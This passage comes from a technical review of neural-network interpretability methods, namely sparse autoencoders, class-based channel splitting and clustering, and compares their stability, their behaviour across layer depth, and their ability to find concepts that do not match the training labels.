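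Splitting a dog feature into spaniel and terrier features is not necessarily a failure, because spaniels and terriers are different. But it means we can't infer how many features the network has from the number of units in an SAE. Researchers have to choose how fine the concepts should be, and dictionary size controls this much as the distance threshold does in clustering.

Feature absorption is more misleading. Suppose the network represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so a dog photo has the activation vector (1, 1). An SAE could reconstruct it with an animal unit and a dog unit, each at 1, for a total activation of 2. It could also learn the direction (0.71, 0.71) for dogs and use that unit alone, at 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a smaller penalty. The "animal" unit then responds to every animal except dogs.

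Chanin and colleagues described such a case in a language model. A unit that seemed to detect words starting with "s" was inactive on the word "short", because another unit for that word had absorbed the first-letter information. The error is hard to notice from top-activating examples, since all of them fit the description. Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active units doesn't prevent this, because absorption still frees a unit.

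Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by training nested dictionaries. The first few units are trained to rebuild each activation vector on their own, and so is each larger group that includes them, up to the full dictionary. In the example, if the smallest group contains the animal unit but no dog unit, keeping the animal unit on for dog photos reduces that group's squared error from 2 to 1. The dog unit, available only in a larger group, can then represent what distinguishes dogs from other animals.

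On DINOv2-B/14, BatchTopK SAEs had nearly the same C-Score (50.6) and *R*² (89.2%) as Matryoshka SAEs. But neither measure tests for absorption. An animal unit that ignores dogs could be just as coherent as one that responds to them.

### Different seeds, different directions

The features an SAE learns depend on the random weights it starts training from. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that determines those weights. Two such SAEs had only about 30% of their features in common, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026).

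*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes how to measure how many units two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) share. The method is to compute the cosine similarity between every direction in one SAE and every direction in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Under the strictest definition, two units are shared only if the encoders and decoders give the same pairing and both similarities exceed 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so units counted as shared can still differ considerably.

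Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each unit reappears by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units and *k* = 64. They called a unit stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, and unstable if no more than 5% did. About 52% of units were stable and 10% unstable. The study used a looser definition of a match and a different network from Paulo and Belrose's, so the 52% is not directly comparable with their 30%.

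Both research groups found that TopK SAEs become less stable as *k* increases. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, raising *k* from 32 to 80 improved reconstruction but reduced the stable share from 62% to 50%. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each setting on Pythia-70m, a small language model. After a billion tokens, 64.2% of units were stable at *k* = 64, 55.7% at *k* = 128 and only 3.4% at *k* = 256. Part of the drop at *k* = 256 came from units that almost never activated, but only about 16% of the active units were stable. All these SAEs processed their training data in the same order, so fully independent runs would probably be less stable.

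The effect of the SAE's type is less clear. The table compares Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 with Bağcı and colleagues' results for DINOv2-B/14. The last column gives the average similarity between paired directions from different runs.

| SAE | Active units, GPT-2 | Explained variance, GPT-2 | Stable units, GPT-2 | Unstable units, GPT-2 | Similarity, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
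| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% | 13.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% | 13.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% | 81.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% | 58.9% |

The original ReLU design was the most stable in GPT-2 and the least stable in DINOv2. The measures differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The ReLU and JumpReLU runs on DINOv2 had almost nothing in common, since their similarity of 13% is about what two sets of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions would produce when paired. Training may have barely moved the directions from their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues observed something similar in language models, where the loss levelled off early while the directions stayed near their initial values. These results don't establish either ranking as a general property of the designs.

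### What happens to the unstable units

An unstable unit may still be meaningful, because two dictionaries can cover the same part of activation space with different directions. For example, three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space span the same space as a rotated set of axes. If one rotated axis is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), its cosine similarity with each original axis is only 0.58, so it matches none of them.

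Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable directions from one run occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and those dimensions largely reappeared in other runs. The same pattern appeared in a synthetic test, where features confined to a shared plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the others almost always did. The seed therefore seems to affect how an SAE divides a region more than which regions it covers, although Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable unit.

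Gerasimov and colleagues also found that switching off random groups of stable units damaged the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable units. Automatically generated descriptions of the unstable units were more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable units, while "phrase" appeared in 4%, compared with 32% for stable units.

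Longer training reduces the share of unstable directions, but in the main GPT-2 setting that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried pooling the directions from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and starting a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. The further training made some directions less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can still help reconstruction.

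Archetypal SAEs limit the effect of the random seed by requiring each direction to be close to a weighted average of real activation vectors. In DINOv2-B/14, they were the most stable of the SAEs, but their *R*² was about 4 percentage points lower than that of TopK SAEs.

Lim and colleagues fitted a classifier to six measurements from a single run to identify stable units without training several SAEs. Given a stable and an unstable unit, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking only by how often each unit was active. The best single measurement was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a unit's direction and its ten nearest neighbours, which achieved 82% alone.

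Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since an isolated direction seems easier for every run to find. Because a crowded unit could also match a neighbour of its true counterpart by accident, they compared when the matched units were active. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so most matches were genuine. One explanation they suggest is that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run devotes many units to. If so, some feature splitting may be quite reproducible.

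The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 small it scored 77%, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the measurements to suit that network. Without rescaling, it scored 41%, which is worse than chance.

### Random networks and random directions

A unit can have a convincing description even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that automatic methods still produced plausible descriptions of the units. This is probably because even a random transformer gives different words different activation vectors, so an SAE can find units that respond to particular words. Those descriptions may be accurate, but they describe patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned.

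Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with a randomly initialised GPT-2. The descriptions again scored highly, but the share of stable units fell sharply, leaving most units unstable. Training several SAEs can therefore reveal a problem that the description score does not show.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made the SAE partly random instead. One version kept the directions fixed at their random starting values, and a second kept the encoder's weights fixed. A third, called "soft-frozen", kept each direction's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher. They tested these versions on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Their paper's abstract and introduction summarise the results as follows.

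| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labelled properties from a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the network's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. In a separate test with known features, most SAE types missed the great majority of those features despite good reconstruction.

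The results for real networks are less damaging than they first appear. The partly random SAEs leave 21% of the variance unexplained instead of 15%, which is 40% more error. The soft-frozen version is also far from random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, and the encoder is free to learn when to use that direction. The fully frozen versions are a stricter control. Still, a new SAE design should beat all three versions, because a high description score alone is easy to achieve.

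Both controls used language models, so they are weaker evidence about SAEs for images. The stability results are limited because a comparison between seeds would detect fully frozen random directions but might miss absorption. Every run minimises the same loss, so an "animal" unit that ignores dogs could reappear under every seed and still match the network's own feature poorly.

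## Whether class labels work better in later layers

Hesse and colleagues tested their class-based split only on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, partly because they suspected that later layers, which have more meaningful concepts, are easier to split. In their conclusion, they again describe this only as a possibility.

Two better-supported claims are easy to confuse with this suspicion. One is that a simple classifier can predict class labels more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones. The other is that neurons in later layers match whole objects more often, and colours or textures less often. Both could be true even if splitting a late channel by class did not produce two purer channels.

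### When a class-based split can succeed

A simple model shows what the class-based split needs from a layer. Suppose a channel responds to two concepts, each through its own upstream channel. On photos of one class, the first concept supplies a share *p* of the channel's average value and the second supplies the rest. On photos of another class, the shares are reversed. The average relevance vectors are then (*p*, 1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*, *p*), and their cosine similarity is

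2*p*(1 − *p*) / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

The last two columns of the table assume that the method gives each connection to the class that uses it more.

| Share *p* | Cosine similarity | Below 0.5? | First new channel, first class | First new channel, second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | No | not split | not split |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | No | not split | not split |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | No | not split | not split |
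| 0.8 | 0.47 | Yes | 80% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | Yes | 90% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | Yes | 100% | 0% |

The channel mixes the same two concepts in every row, but the method detects the mixture only when *p* is above about 0.79. Each concept has to occur mainly in one of the two classes, though it doesn't have to be a class itself.

Class labels are likely to work poorly in early layers. An early channel might respond to both vertical edges and the colour green, which appear in photos of almost any class, so *p* would be close to 0.5 for most pairs of classes. The method would then leave the channel whole. A fair comparison between layers therefore has to count the mixed channels the method misses as well as score the ones it splits.

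The 3% rule for choosing candidate channels is also less strict in earlier layers, which have fewer channels. The first group of blocks in ResNet-50 outputs 256 channels, so an equal share of the attribution is 0.39%. A channel there needs about eight times an equal share to qualify, compared with about 60 times in the last layer. Using the same threshold in every layer would therefore make it easier for early channels to qualify for reasons unrelated to their concepts.

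### Reading class labels off each layer

In a classic 2016 study, Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to each layer of image classifiers and found that the probes separated the classes better with each successive layer.

Training almost guarantees that class labels work better in later layers. The final layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training adjusts the earlier layers to produce activation vectors that a linear classifier can separate. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so later layers add no information about the image. They change the form of the existing information, and the class labels determine which form is useful.

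Neural collapse is the extreme case. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020, in image classifiers trained long after they had stopped making mistakes on the training set. In the last layer before the classifier, the activation vectors of each class converge towards their average, and the class averages spread out until every pair is equally far apart.

A simple way to measure the shrinkage is to compare the spread within classes to the spread between them:

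average squared distance from each image to its class average / average squared distance from the class averages to the overall average.

For the earlier table of nine photos of lipsticks, boars and empty rooms, this ratio is 1.11/2.22, or 0.5. Complete collapse would reduce it to 0, with all three lipstick photos at exactly the same point.

Even complete collapse wouldn't make individual neurons monosemantic. With three classes and two neurons, it would arrange the classes in the same triangle as the features in the first section. A linear probe would classify every photo correctly, but the second neuron would still respond equally to two unrelated classes. Adding 1 to every value, so that none are negative, wouldn't change this. So high probe accuracy in a late layer isn't evidence that its neurons are easy to interpret.

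Collapse could still help the class-based split, which averages contribution vectors over each class and can hide differences between photos. If the preceding layer had collapsed too, photos in the same class would have nearly identical contribution vectors, so averaging would hide very little. There are signs of this in ResNet-50, where Dreyer and colleagues found that photos of lacewings had nearly identical contribution vectors for one late neuron. However, collapse is often incomplete, and differences within a class can remain.

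The same shrinkage would also help methods that don't use labels. If all photos of a class produce nearly the same activations, clustering will find the classes without labels. Labels could then work very well in the last layer and still have no advantage over clustering.

### What neurons respond to at different depths

The main evidence about individual neurons comes from Network Dissection, which compares each channel with human annotations. In the image classifiers Bau and colleagues examined in 2017, early layers contained mostly colour and texture detectors, while object and part detectors became common towards the final layers. In 2020, Bau and colleagues examined every convolutional layer of a scene classifier and found most of its object detectors in the last few layers.

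These results support the idea that later neurons respond to more meaningful things, but the objects they respond to aren't necessarily the network's classes. The network in the 2020 study learned to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens. If a channel responded to both beds and ovens, splitting it by scene might separate them, because beds are mostly in bedrooms and ovens in kitchens. The method probably wouldn't separate beds from lamps, which appear in the same room.

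The number of detectors is also weak evidence about polysemanticity, because Network Dissection labels each channel with only the concept it matches best. Some early channels may look uninterpretable only because no one annotated what they detect, such as an edge at a particular angle.

O'Mahony and colleagues looked at polysemanticity directly in a late layer of Inception V3, which they chose because they expected it to represent complex concepts. Most of the neurons they analysed were polysemantic to some degree. They suggest this may be because later layers have a very large number of features to represent. The toy models in the first section provide another possible reason. Rare features are more likely to share neurons than common ones, and a feature such as "apple" is much rarer than an edge.

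This finding is a reason not to expect late neurons to match classes one to one. It is not evidence against splitting channels by class, which can only help when channels are polysemantic. But it does suggest that ImageNet's 1,000 class labels may be too few to name all the features in a late layer. One of the neurons that O'Mahony and colleagues considered monosemantic responds to elliptical shapes in many categories of objects, which no single class label describes. They studied only one layer closely, so their results don't show whether neurons become more or less polysemantic with depth.

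Labels might also matter because they shape the last layer during training. Bağcı and colleagues tested the last layers of DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels, and a ViT-B/16 trained with them. The table shows SIM@1, which measures how well one named concept predicts a unit's activation.

| Units | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| Semi-NMF | 25.7 | 14.6 |
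| BatchTopK SAE | 30.0 | 34.4 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 31.8 | 32.8 |
| Archetypal SAE | 33.0 | 45.1 |
| DUNE | 34.1 | 42.9 |

The original neurons were about equally hard to name in both networks, so training with labels did not produce clean class neurons. DUNE's subunits were easier to name in the label-trained network, which would make sense if label training produced more nameable concepts but left them mixed in individual neurons. However, the two networks also differ in training images and patch size. The Archetypal SAE's score in the label-trained network is uncertain, and Semi-NMF did much worse there. These results are weak evidence for the idea, though they give a reason to test it.

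Classes can be easy to read from a network's last layer even when the network wasn't trained on labels. DINOv2 was trained without class labels, and ImageNet accuracy with its features was within one percentage point of the label-trained network's.

### Language models peak earlier

In language models, an intermediate layer is often a better place to look for meaning than the last layer. Skean and colleagues compared layers in *Layer by Layer* (2025) using a benchmark that tests how useful a text's activation vectors are for tasks such as sorting and matching passages. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports the same pattern in three language models, where using the best intermediate layer improved results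 by at least 2%.

Choosing the layer after seeing the scores could account for part of a small improvement. If all the layers were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, one of the many intermediate layers would usually beat the last. This is unlikely to explain a 16-point difference, or why the best layers tend to be near the middle.

Skean and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers have discarded superficial detail but still keep information that later layers compress away. A language model is also trained to predict the next token (a word or word fragment), so its last layers have to turn a representation of the text into that prediction. The topic of a passage, such as sport, is useful for predicting the token, but the model doesn't have to output the topic itself.

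Comparisons across languages show a similar pattern. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study of multilingual models where correlations between languages rose until about three quarters of the way through the network and then fell. The proposed explanation is that the first and last layers handle the specific language, while the layers between them represent concepts that languages share. The same paper cites Aw and Toneva, who measured how well each layer's activations match brain activity. In the four models they tested, improvements in this match appeared in the intermediate layers or were spread across the network, but never peaked in the last layer.

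Most of these studies score whole layers, so they don't show whether the neurons are easier to separate. Bağcı and colleagues tested this more directly on Gemma 3 270M. At both layer 13 and layer 16, they scored 12 sets of units: the original neurons, DUNE's subunits, and ten sets from SAEs and transcoders.

| Test | Sets scoring higher at layer 13 | Sets scoring higher at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
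| Finding the intruder | 12 | 0 |
| Predicting how strongly a unit activates | 11 | 1 |
| Predicting which passages activate a unit | 10 | 2 |
| Telling passages apart by embedding | 4 | 8 |

Most of the differences were small. The original neurons had intruder scores of 20.5 at layer 13 and 20.3 at layer 16, both close to the score expected from guessing. The largest difference was for the Archetypal SAE, which scored 31.5 at layer 13 and 24.4 at layer 16. Its reconstruction was also less accurate at layer 13, with an *R*² of 86% instead of 95%, so the two versions differ in more than depth. The results are modest evidence against a general rule that later units are easier to interpret.

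Hesse and colleagues could still be right about image classifiers, where the last layer is trained on the same labels that their method uses. But these findings suggest a narrower version of their idea, that labels work best in the layers whose training task depends on them. For topic labels in a language model, those might be the middle layers. Haider and colleagues' results loosely fit this, since the label ranges in GPT-2 began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

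### Unlabelled splits near the end of a network

Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to the last three layers of DINOv2-B/14. This is the closest available comparison of neuron splitting at different depths in an image network, although all three layers are late.

| Units | C-Score, layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | SIM@1, layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 37.0 | 30.7 | 36.2 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
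| BatchTopK SAE | 51.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 18.0 | 16.1 | 30.0 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.9 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 31.8 |
| DUNE | about 70 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 34.1 |

DUNE's C-Score was highest at layer 10, the earliest of the three layers, so coherence didn't rise steadily with depth. But the C-Score compares images in the activation space of the layer under study, so each layer has its own standard of similarity. The original neurons, the SAEs and DUNE all had lower scores at layer 11, which suggests that the images were less similar in that layer's space. At layer 11, DUNE also produced about six subunits per neuron instead of eight and used half as many examples per neuron.

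SIM@1 is easier to compare across layers because it uses the same outside networks for each one. On this measure, DUNE and both SAEs did best at layer 12, and the SAEs improved greatly between layers 11 and 12. This is the best evidence here that later concepts are easier to separate, or at least easier to name. The original neurons improved only slightly, so the named concepts in the last layer still don't line up with single neurons. The concepts don't have to be ImageNet classes, so a higher score doesn't show that class labels would have found the same units.

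Depth also affects how much an inexact method reduces the network's accuracy. The Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed layer 12 more accurately than layer 10, with an *R*² of 90% instead of 84%. Yet replacing layer 12 with its reconstruction reduced ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for layer 10. This may be because later layers can shrink or outweigh an error in layer 10, whereas an error in layer 12 goes almost directly to the classifier. An exact split, whether by class or by clustering, is therefore most useful in the last layer.

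DUNE doesn't use class labels, so its scores can't show whether labels work better in later layers. But researchers could compare its clusters with the labels afterwards. If 900 of a cluster's 1,000 examples came from one class, that label would describe the cluster well. If the examples were split equally among 40 classes, each a breed of dog, each class would account for only 2.5% of them, and a method that compares two classes at a time would have trouble finding the cluster. Repeating the comparison at every layer would show whether clusters match classes more closely in later layers. Bağcı and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

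DUNE's minimum cluster size could make the clusters look less class-like than the layer really is. The sample contains about 2.6 million tokens from 1,000 classes, or 2,600 per class, and many of those tokens show only background. With a minimum of 1,000, a cluster from a single class would have to include at least 38% of that class's tokens, so many class-specific groups would be too small. Bağcı and colleagues tried a minimum of 100 in a separate test, which reduces the requirement to about 4%.

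### The missing experiment

Testing the suspicion directly would mean running the class-based split on many layers of the same network. This should be fairly cheap, since the method requires no training. The hard part is making the comparison fair:

1. Choose candidate channels with a threshold that depends on the number of channels in the layer, and report how many channels qualify and how many are split.
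2. Split the same channels with an unlabelled method such as DUNE, and again at random, with the same number of new units each time.
3. Score every unit with annotations that played no part in the split, including colours and textures as well as objects. With object annotations alone, the early layers would be almost certain to lose.
4. Measure the improvement over the original channel using the same outside standard for every layer, instead of comparing images in each layer's own activation space.

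The scores should also cover images from every class. Hesse and colleagues' published averages include only photos from the two chosen classes, and only those where the original channel supplied more than 3% of the attribution, because a relative activation means little when the concept is absent. That is reasonable for checking whether a split separates two known concepts, but it can't show what else the new channels respond to.

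Each position in an early layer also depends on a small patch of the image, sometimes only a few pixels wide. Such a patch may contain too little for CLIP or human judges to identify, even if the channel responds to it very consistently. Pixel-level annotations of colour and texture would be a better test, though they would not cover patterns that no one had named.

The comparison with unlabelled splitting matters most for interpreting the result. Suppose the class-based split improved a coherence score by 2 points in an early layer and by 20 in the last one. If DUNE's unlabelled split improved it by the same amounts, later layers would be easier to split by either method. If DUNE improved it by 15 points in both layers, labels would have gone from a clear disadvantage to a small advantage, which would fit Hesse and colleagues' suspicion.

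Researchers could also train one ResNet-50 on object classes, another on scene classes and a third without labels, then split the features in all three using the same object classes. If the split worked best in the last layer of all three, late layers would probably be better suited to object labels in general. If this happened only in the network trained on object classes, the advantage would come from using the labels the network had learned to predict and wouldn't carry over to networks trained on other tasks.

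## Whether the methods find concepts that do not match the labels

A network can represent many things that its training labels don't name. An image classifier trained on ImageNet has an output for cauliflowers, but it may also represent wheels, dark backgrounds or a watermark if they help it classify photos. Finding such concepts is the main reason to use a method that doesn't need labels, since a researcher who already has labels for a concept can fit a direction to them.

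A concept can fail to match the labels in four ways:

- It may be part of one class, like clock radios within the class "digital clock".
- Several classes may share it, as buses and bicycles share wheels.
- It may appear in only a minority of a class's images and have nothing to do with the class, like a watermark.
- It may have no ready name, like an arrangement of edges that nobody has described.

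These can overlap. A watermark may appear in several classes, for example, and a shape that many classes share may have no name.

### What each method's rules allow

The rules of each method already imply a good deal about which of these concepts it can isolate.

| Method | Part of one class | Shared by several classes | In a minority of a class's images | No ready name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-based split | No | If only one of the two compared classes has it | No | Yes, but under a class's name |
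| Clustering top images | If it supplies enough of them | Yes | If it supplies enough of them | Yes, as a group of images |
| DUNE | If it fills much of the class | Yes | Only if it is large or widespread | Yes, as a group of images |
| Sparse autoencoder | If frequent or strong enough | Yes, perhaps with gaps | If strong enough | Yes, as a group of inputs |

The class-based split compares the averages of two classes, so it never separates two concepts that occur in the same class. It also ignores any channel that matters in fewer than 75% of a class's images, such as one that detects only an occasional watermark.

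A watermark can still affect the new channels if the original channel qualifies for another reason. Suppose the channel for clocks and cauliflowers also receives an input of 2 from an upstream watermark detector whenever a photo has a watermark. If 20% of clock photos and no cauliflower photos have one, the detector contributes an average of 0.4 for clocks and 0 for cauliflowers. The method then assigns the connection to the new clock channel, which will respond to watermarks on any photo. If 20% of both classes have one, the averages are equal and every new channel keeps the connection. The method does not create a separate channel for watermarks in either case.

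The labels restrict the method less when classes share a concept. Suppose a channel responds to wheels and to fur, and the method compares buses with spaniels. It splits the channel into two, one that keeps the connections for wheels and one that keeps those for fur. The labels only determine which connections each new channel keeps, so the wheel channel will also respond to taxis and bicycles if the same upstream channels detect their wheels. A researcher would have to look at other classes to notice that "bus channel" is the wrong name for it.

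Clustering a neuron's top-activating images needs no labels, but it can miss a concept that few of those images show. O'Mahony and colleagues keep 100 images per neuron and discard clusters of fewer than five. If each top image has a 2% chance of showing a given concept, the chance that five or more show it is about 5%. That rises to 56% if each image has a 5% chance, and to 98% if each has a 10% chance. They also use only 130 images from each class, so for a watermark confined to one class to form a cluster, at least five of that class's images (about 4%) would have to contain it and reach the neuron's top 100.

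PURE has no minimum cluster size, but it fixes the number of clusters at two, which has a similar effect. If a neuron responds to two common concepts and a rare one, k-means will usually group the rare one with one of the common ones.

DUNE samples two random tokens from each of about 1.3 million images and, by default, requires at least 1,000 tokens per cluster. A pattern that covers less of each image must therefore appear in more images to reach that minimum.

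| Share of each image's patches | Images needed for 1,000 tokens | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 3.8% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 100% | 500 | 0.04% |

A watermark that covers 5% of the patches and appears in only one class can't form a cluster, even if it is in all of the class's roughly 1,300 images, because it would supply only about 130 tokens. These figures assume that only the patches under the watermark carry information about it. A vision transformer moves information between patches, so the true requirement may be lower. The tokens also have to be among the 400,000 that activate the neuron most.

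The minimum applies to the whole dataset, so it favours concepts shared across classes. A texture that supplies 20 tokens in each of 50 classes reaches the minimum of 1,000, but a concept confined to one class must account for 38% of that class's tokens. DUNE is therefore better suited to finding shared concepts, such as wheels, than concepts specific to one class, such as clock radios.

The concepts that Bağcı and colleagues describe in language models do not correspond to class labels, because the network had none. One neuron in Gemma 3 270M responded to web styling and conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. DUNE split the sampled neurons into subunits, including ones for music releases and cell biology. However, the automatic test produced descriptions for only eight of the 24 subunits from the web-styling neuron and four of the 19 from the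 other.

For an SAE, the limit comes from how much a new unit reduces the training loss. Suppose a concept appears in a fraction *f* of inputs with strength *s*, along a direction orthogonal to the others. Leaving it out costs *s*² whenever it appears. With an L1 penalty of *λ*, the best coefficient for a unit that represents it is *s* − *λ*/2, which lowers the cost to *λs* − *λ*²/4. The average saving is therefore

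*f* (*s* − *λ*/2)²,

or zero if *s* is below *λ*/2. The table uses *λ* = 0.2.

| Concept | Share of inputs | Strength | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common texture | 20% | 0.5 | 0.032 |
| Rare object | 0.1% | 3 | 0.0084 |
| Watermark | 1% | 0.5 | 0.0016 |
| Very faint texture | 20% | 0.1 | 0 |

The formula does not refer to classes, so an SAE can in principle learn all four kinds of concept. It is less likely to learn faint ones, though, so a rare object can get a unit before a faint watermark that is ten times as common. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but if it is limited to 20 active units and a token contains 25 concepts, it leaves out about five, usually faint ones. Feature absorption can also leave gaps in a shared concept, so that an "animal" unit, for example, does not activate on dogs.

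### Classes hidden under coarser labels

A method can find a concept only if the trained network represents it. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether a classifier discards distinctions that its labels ignore by hiding labels they already had. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, into five unrelated pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the five merged labels, so each output neuron had to respond to two unrelated things.

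To look for the original classes, they took these steps:

1. Reduce the last layer's activation vectors to two numbers each with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Within each merged class, use k-means to find two clusters.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the full activation vectors, with the clusters as labels.
4. Test the classifier on new photos with the ten original labels, using whichever matching of clusters to classes gives the highest accuracy.

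The classifier was right more than 93% of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Guessing between the two classes in each pair would be right at most half the time, so the last layer kept the distinction. The t-SNE method can make clusters look more separate than they are, but an artefact wouldn't have predicted the true classes of new photos, as the clusters did in step 4.

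During training, the activation vectors first gathered into ten groups, one for each original class, and only later into five. Yang and colleagues found that each of the five still contained two smaller groups after 1,000 passes through the data. Neural collapse, the shrinking of each class towards a single point, therefore occurred but was incomplete.

Less distinct concepts were harder to recover. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 official groups of similar classes, and Yang and colleagues trained a network using only the group labels. In one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also stayed mixed. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random, the original classes separated much better.

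This matters for judging the methods in earlier sections. If a method fails to separate bicycles from motorcycles in such a network, the reason may be that the network itself barely distinguishes them. A failure to separate airplanes from dogs would more likely be a fault in the method.

Yang and colleagues found the hidden classes in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and some training settings preserved the classes better than others. The clustering was also given the correct number of classes, which a researcher looking for unknown concepts would not know.

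In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, so the new labels did not match any visible difference. The activation vectors again formed ten groups early in training. Later they moved towards 20 groups, although the ten original classes remained recognisable. The network could fit the random labels only by memorising individual training photos. A cluster in the training data can therefore reflect a memorised label instead of a visible concept, which is a reason to check clusters on new images.

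Yang and colleagues also prove a version of their result for a small network with one hidden layer. The inputs come from four well-separated clouds of points, with two clouds for each label. After training, inputs from the same cloud have much more similar hidden activations than inputs from different clouds with the same label, because the neurons align more with the clouds' centres than with the noise in single examples. The proof's conditions are far from ordinary practice, since the number of input dimensions has to be much larger than the cube of the number of examples. For 100 examples, that means far more than a million dimensions.

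### Finding the hidden classes in single neurons

Yang and colleagues clustered the whole layer, so their experiment doesn't show that any single neuron matched a hidden class. An earlier study suggests that neurons in ordinary networks don't match hidden classes. In *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors*, Li, Jia and Wang (2016) trained networks on broad classes and looked for neurons that responded to the subclasses. They found no clusters relevant to the subclasses in an ordinary network.

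They then divided the neurons of the second-to-last layer into groups and made the neurons in each group compete. If the inputs to a group are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, neuron *i* outputs

exp(*x*ᵢ) / (1 + exp(*x*₁) + … + exp(*x*ₙ)).

With two neurons and inputs of 3 and 1, the outputs are 0.84 and 0.11. The remaining 0.04 is the probability that neither neuron is active, which comes from the 1 in the denominator. The network uses the largest output in each group as its evidence for the broad class, so any neuron in the group can supply it.

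With this change, individual neurons specialised in subclasses that were not in the labels. Li and colleagues used these neurons to classify new images by subclass, with accuracy far above chance and approaching that of a network trained on the subclass labels.

The two studies are compatible because a layer can separate two hidden classes along directions that combine many neurons, even when every single neuron mixes them. The neurons in Li and colleagues' networks matched the subclasses because competition discouraged overlap between them. But competition has to be present during training, so it can't be used to interpret a network that is already trained.

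### A shape in windmills and dogs' ears

When a method groups images by a concept that several classes share, the usual scores may count this as a mistake. The clearest case is neuron 271 in ResNet-50, which Dreyer and colleagues found and which appears to detect triangles. Both dogs' ears and toy windmills activate it, but CLIP separates the two.

Suppose the neuron's top images are two dogs and two windmills. In CLIP, images of the same object are 0.6 apart and a dog is 1.2 from a windmill. If PURE grouped the images by the direction the triangle points, each group might contain one dog and one windmill. The average distance would then be 1.2 within groups and 0.9 between them. This grouping would score worse than the average random grouping, even if the network detects the two kinds of triangle separately.

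Two other neurons show the same disagreement. Neuron 1032 seems to respond to lines that spread out from a point, but CLIP groups the neuron's dog images together. For neuron 1121, CLIP groups the monkey images together, and Dreyer and colleagues don't name the neuron's own pattern. The pattern may be a concept with no ready name, although it could also be a mixture that nobody has managed to separate.

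The class-based split would probably leave neuron 271 whole, as long as the same upstream channels detect the triangles in both classes. That would be correct if the neuron does detect triangles.

However, Dreyer and colleagues inferred that the neuron responds to triangles by looking at photos. They could have missed another property that dogs' ears and toy windmills share. A better test would show the network plain triangles of different colours and sizes on blank backgrounds, along with dogs that have floppy ears. If the neuron responded to the triangles but not to the floppy ears, the interpretation would be much better supported. The test would also work for a pattern with no name, since the researcher only needs to be able to draw it.

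### Dark backgrounds and watermarks

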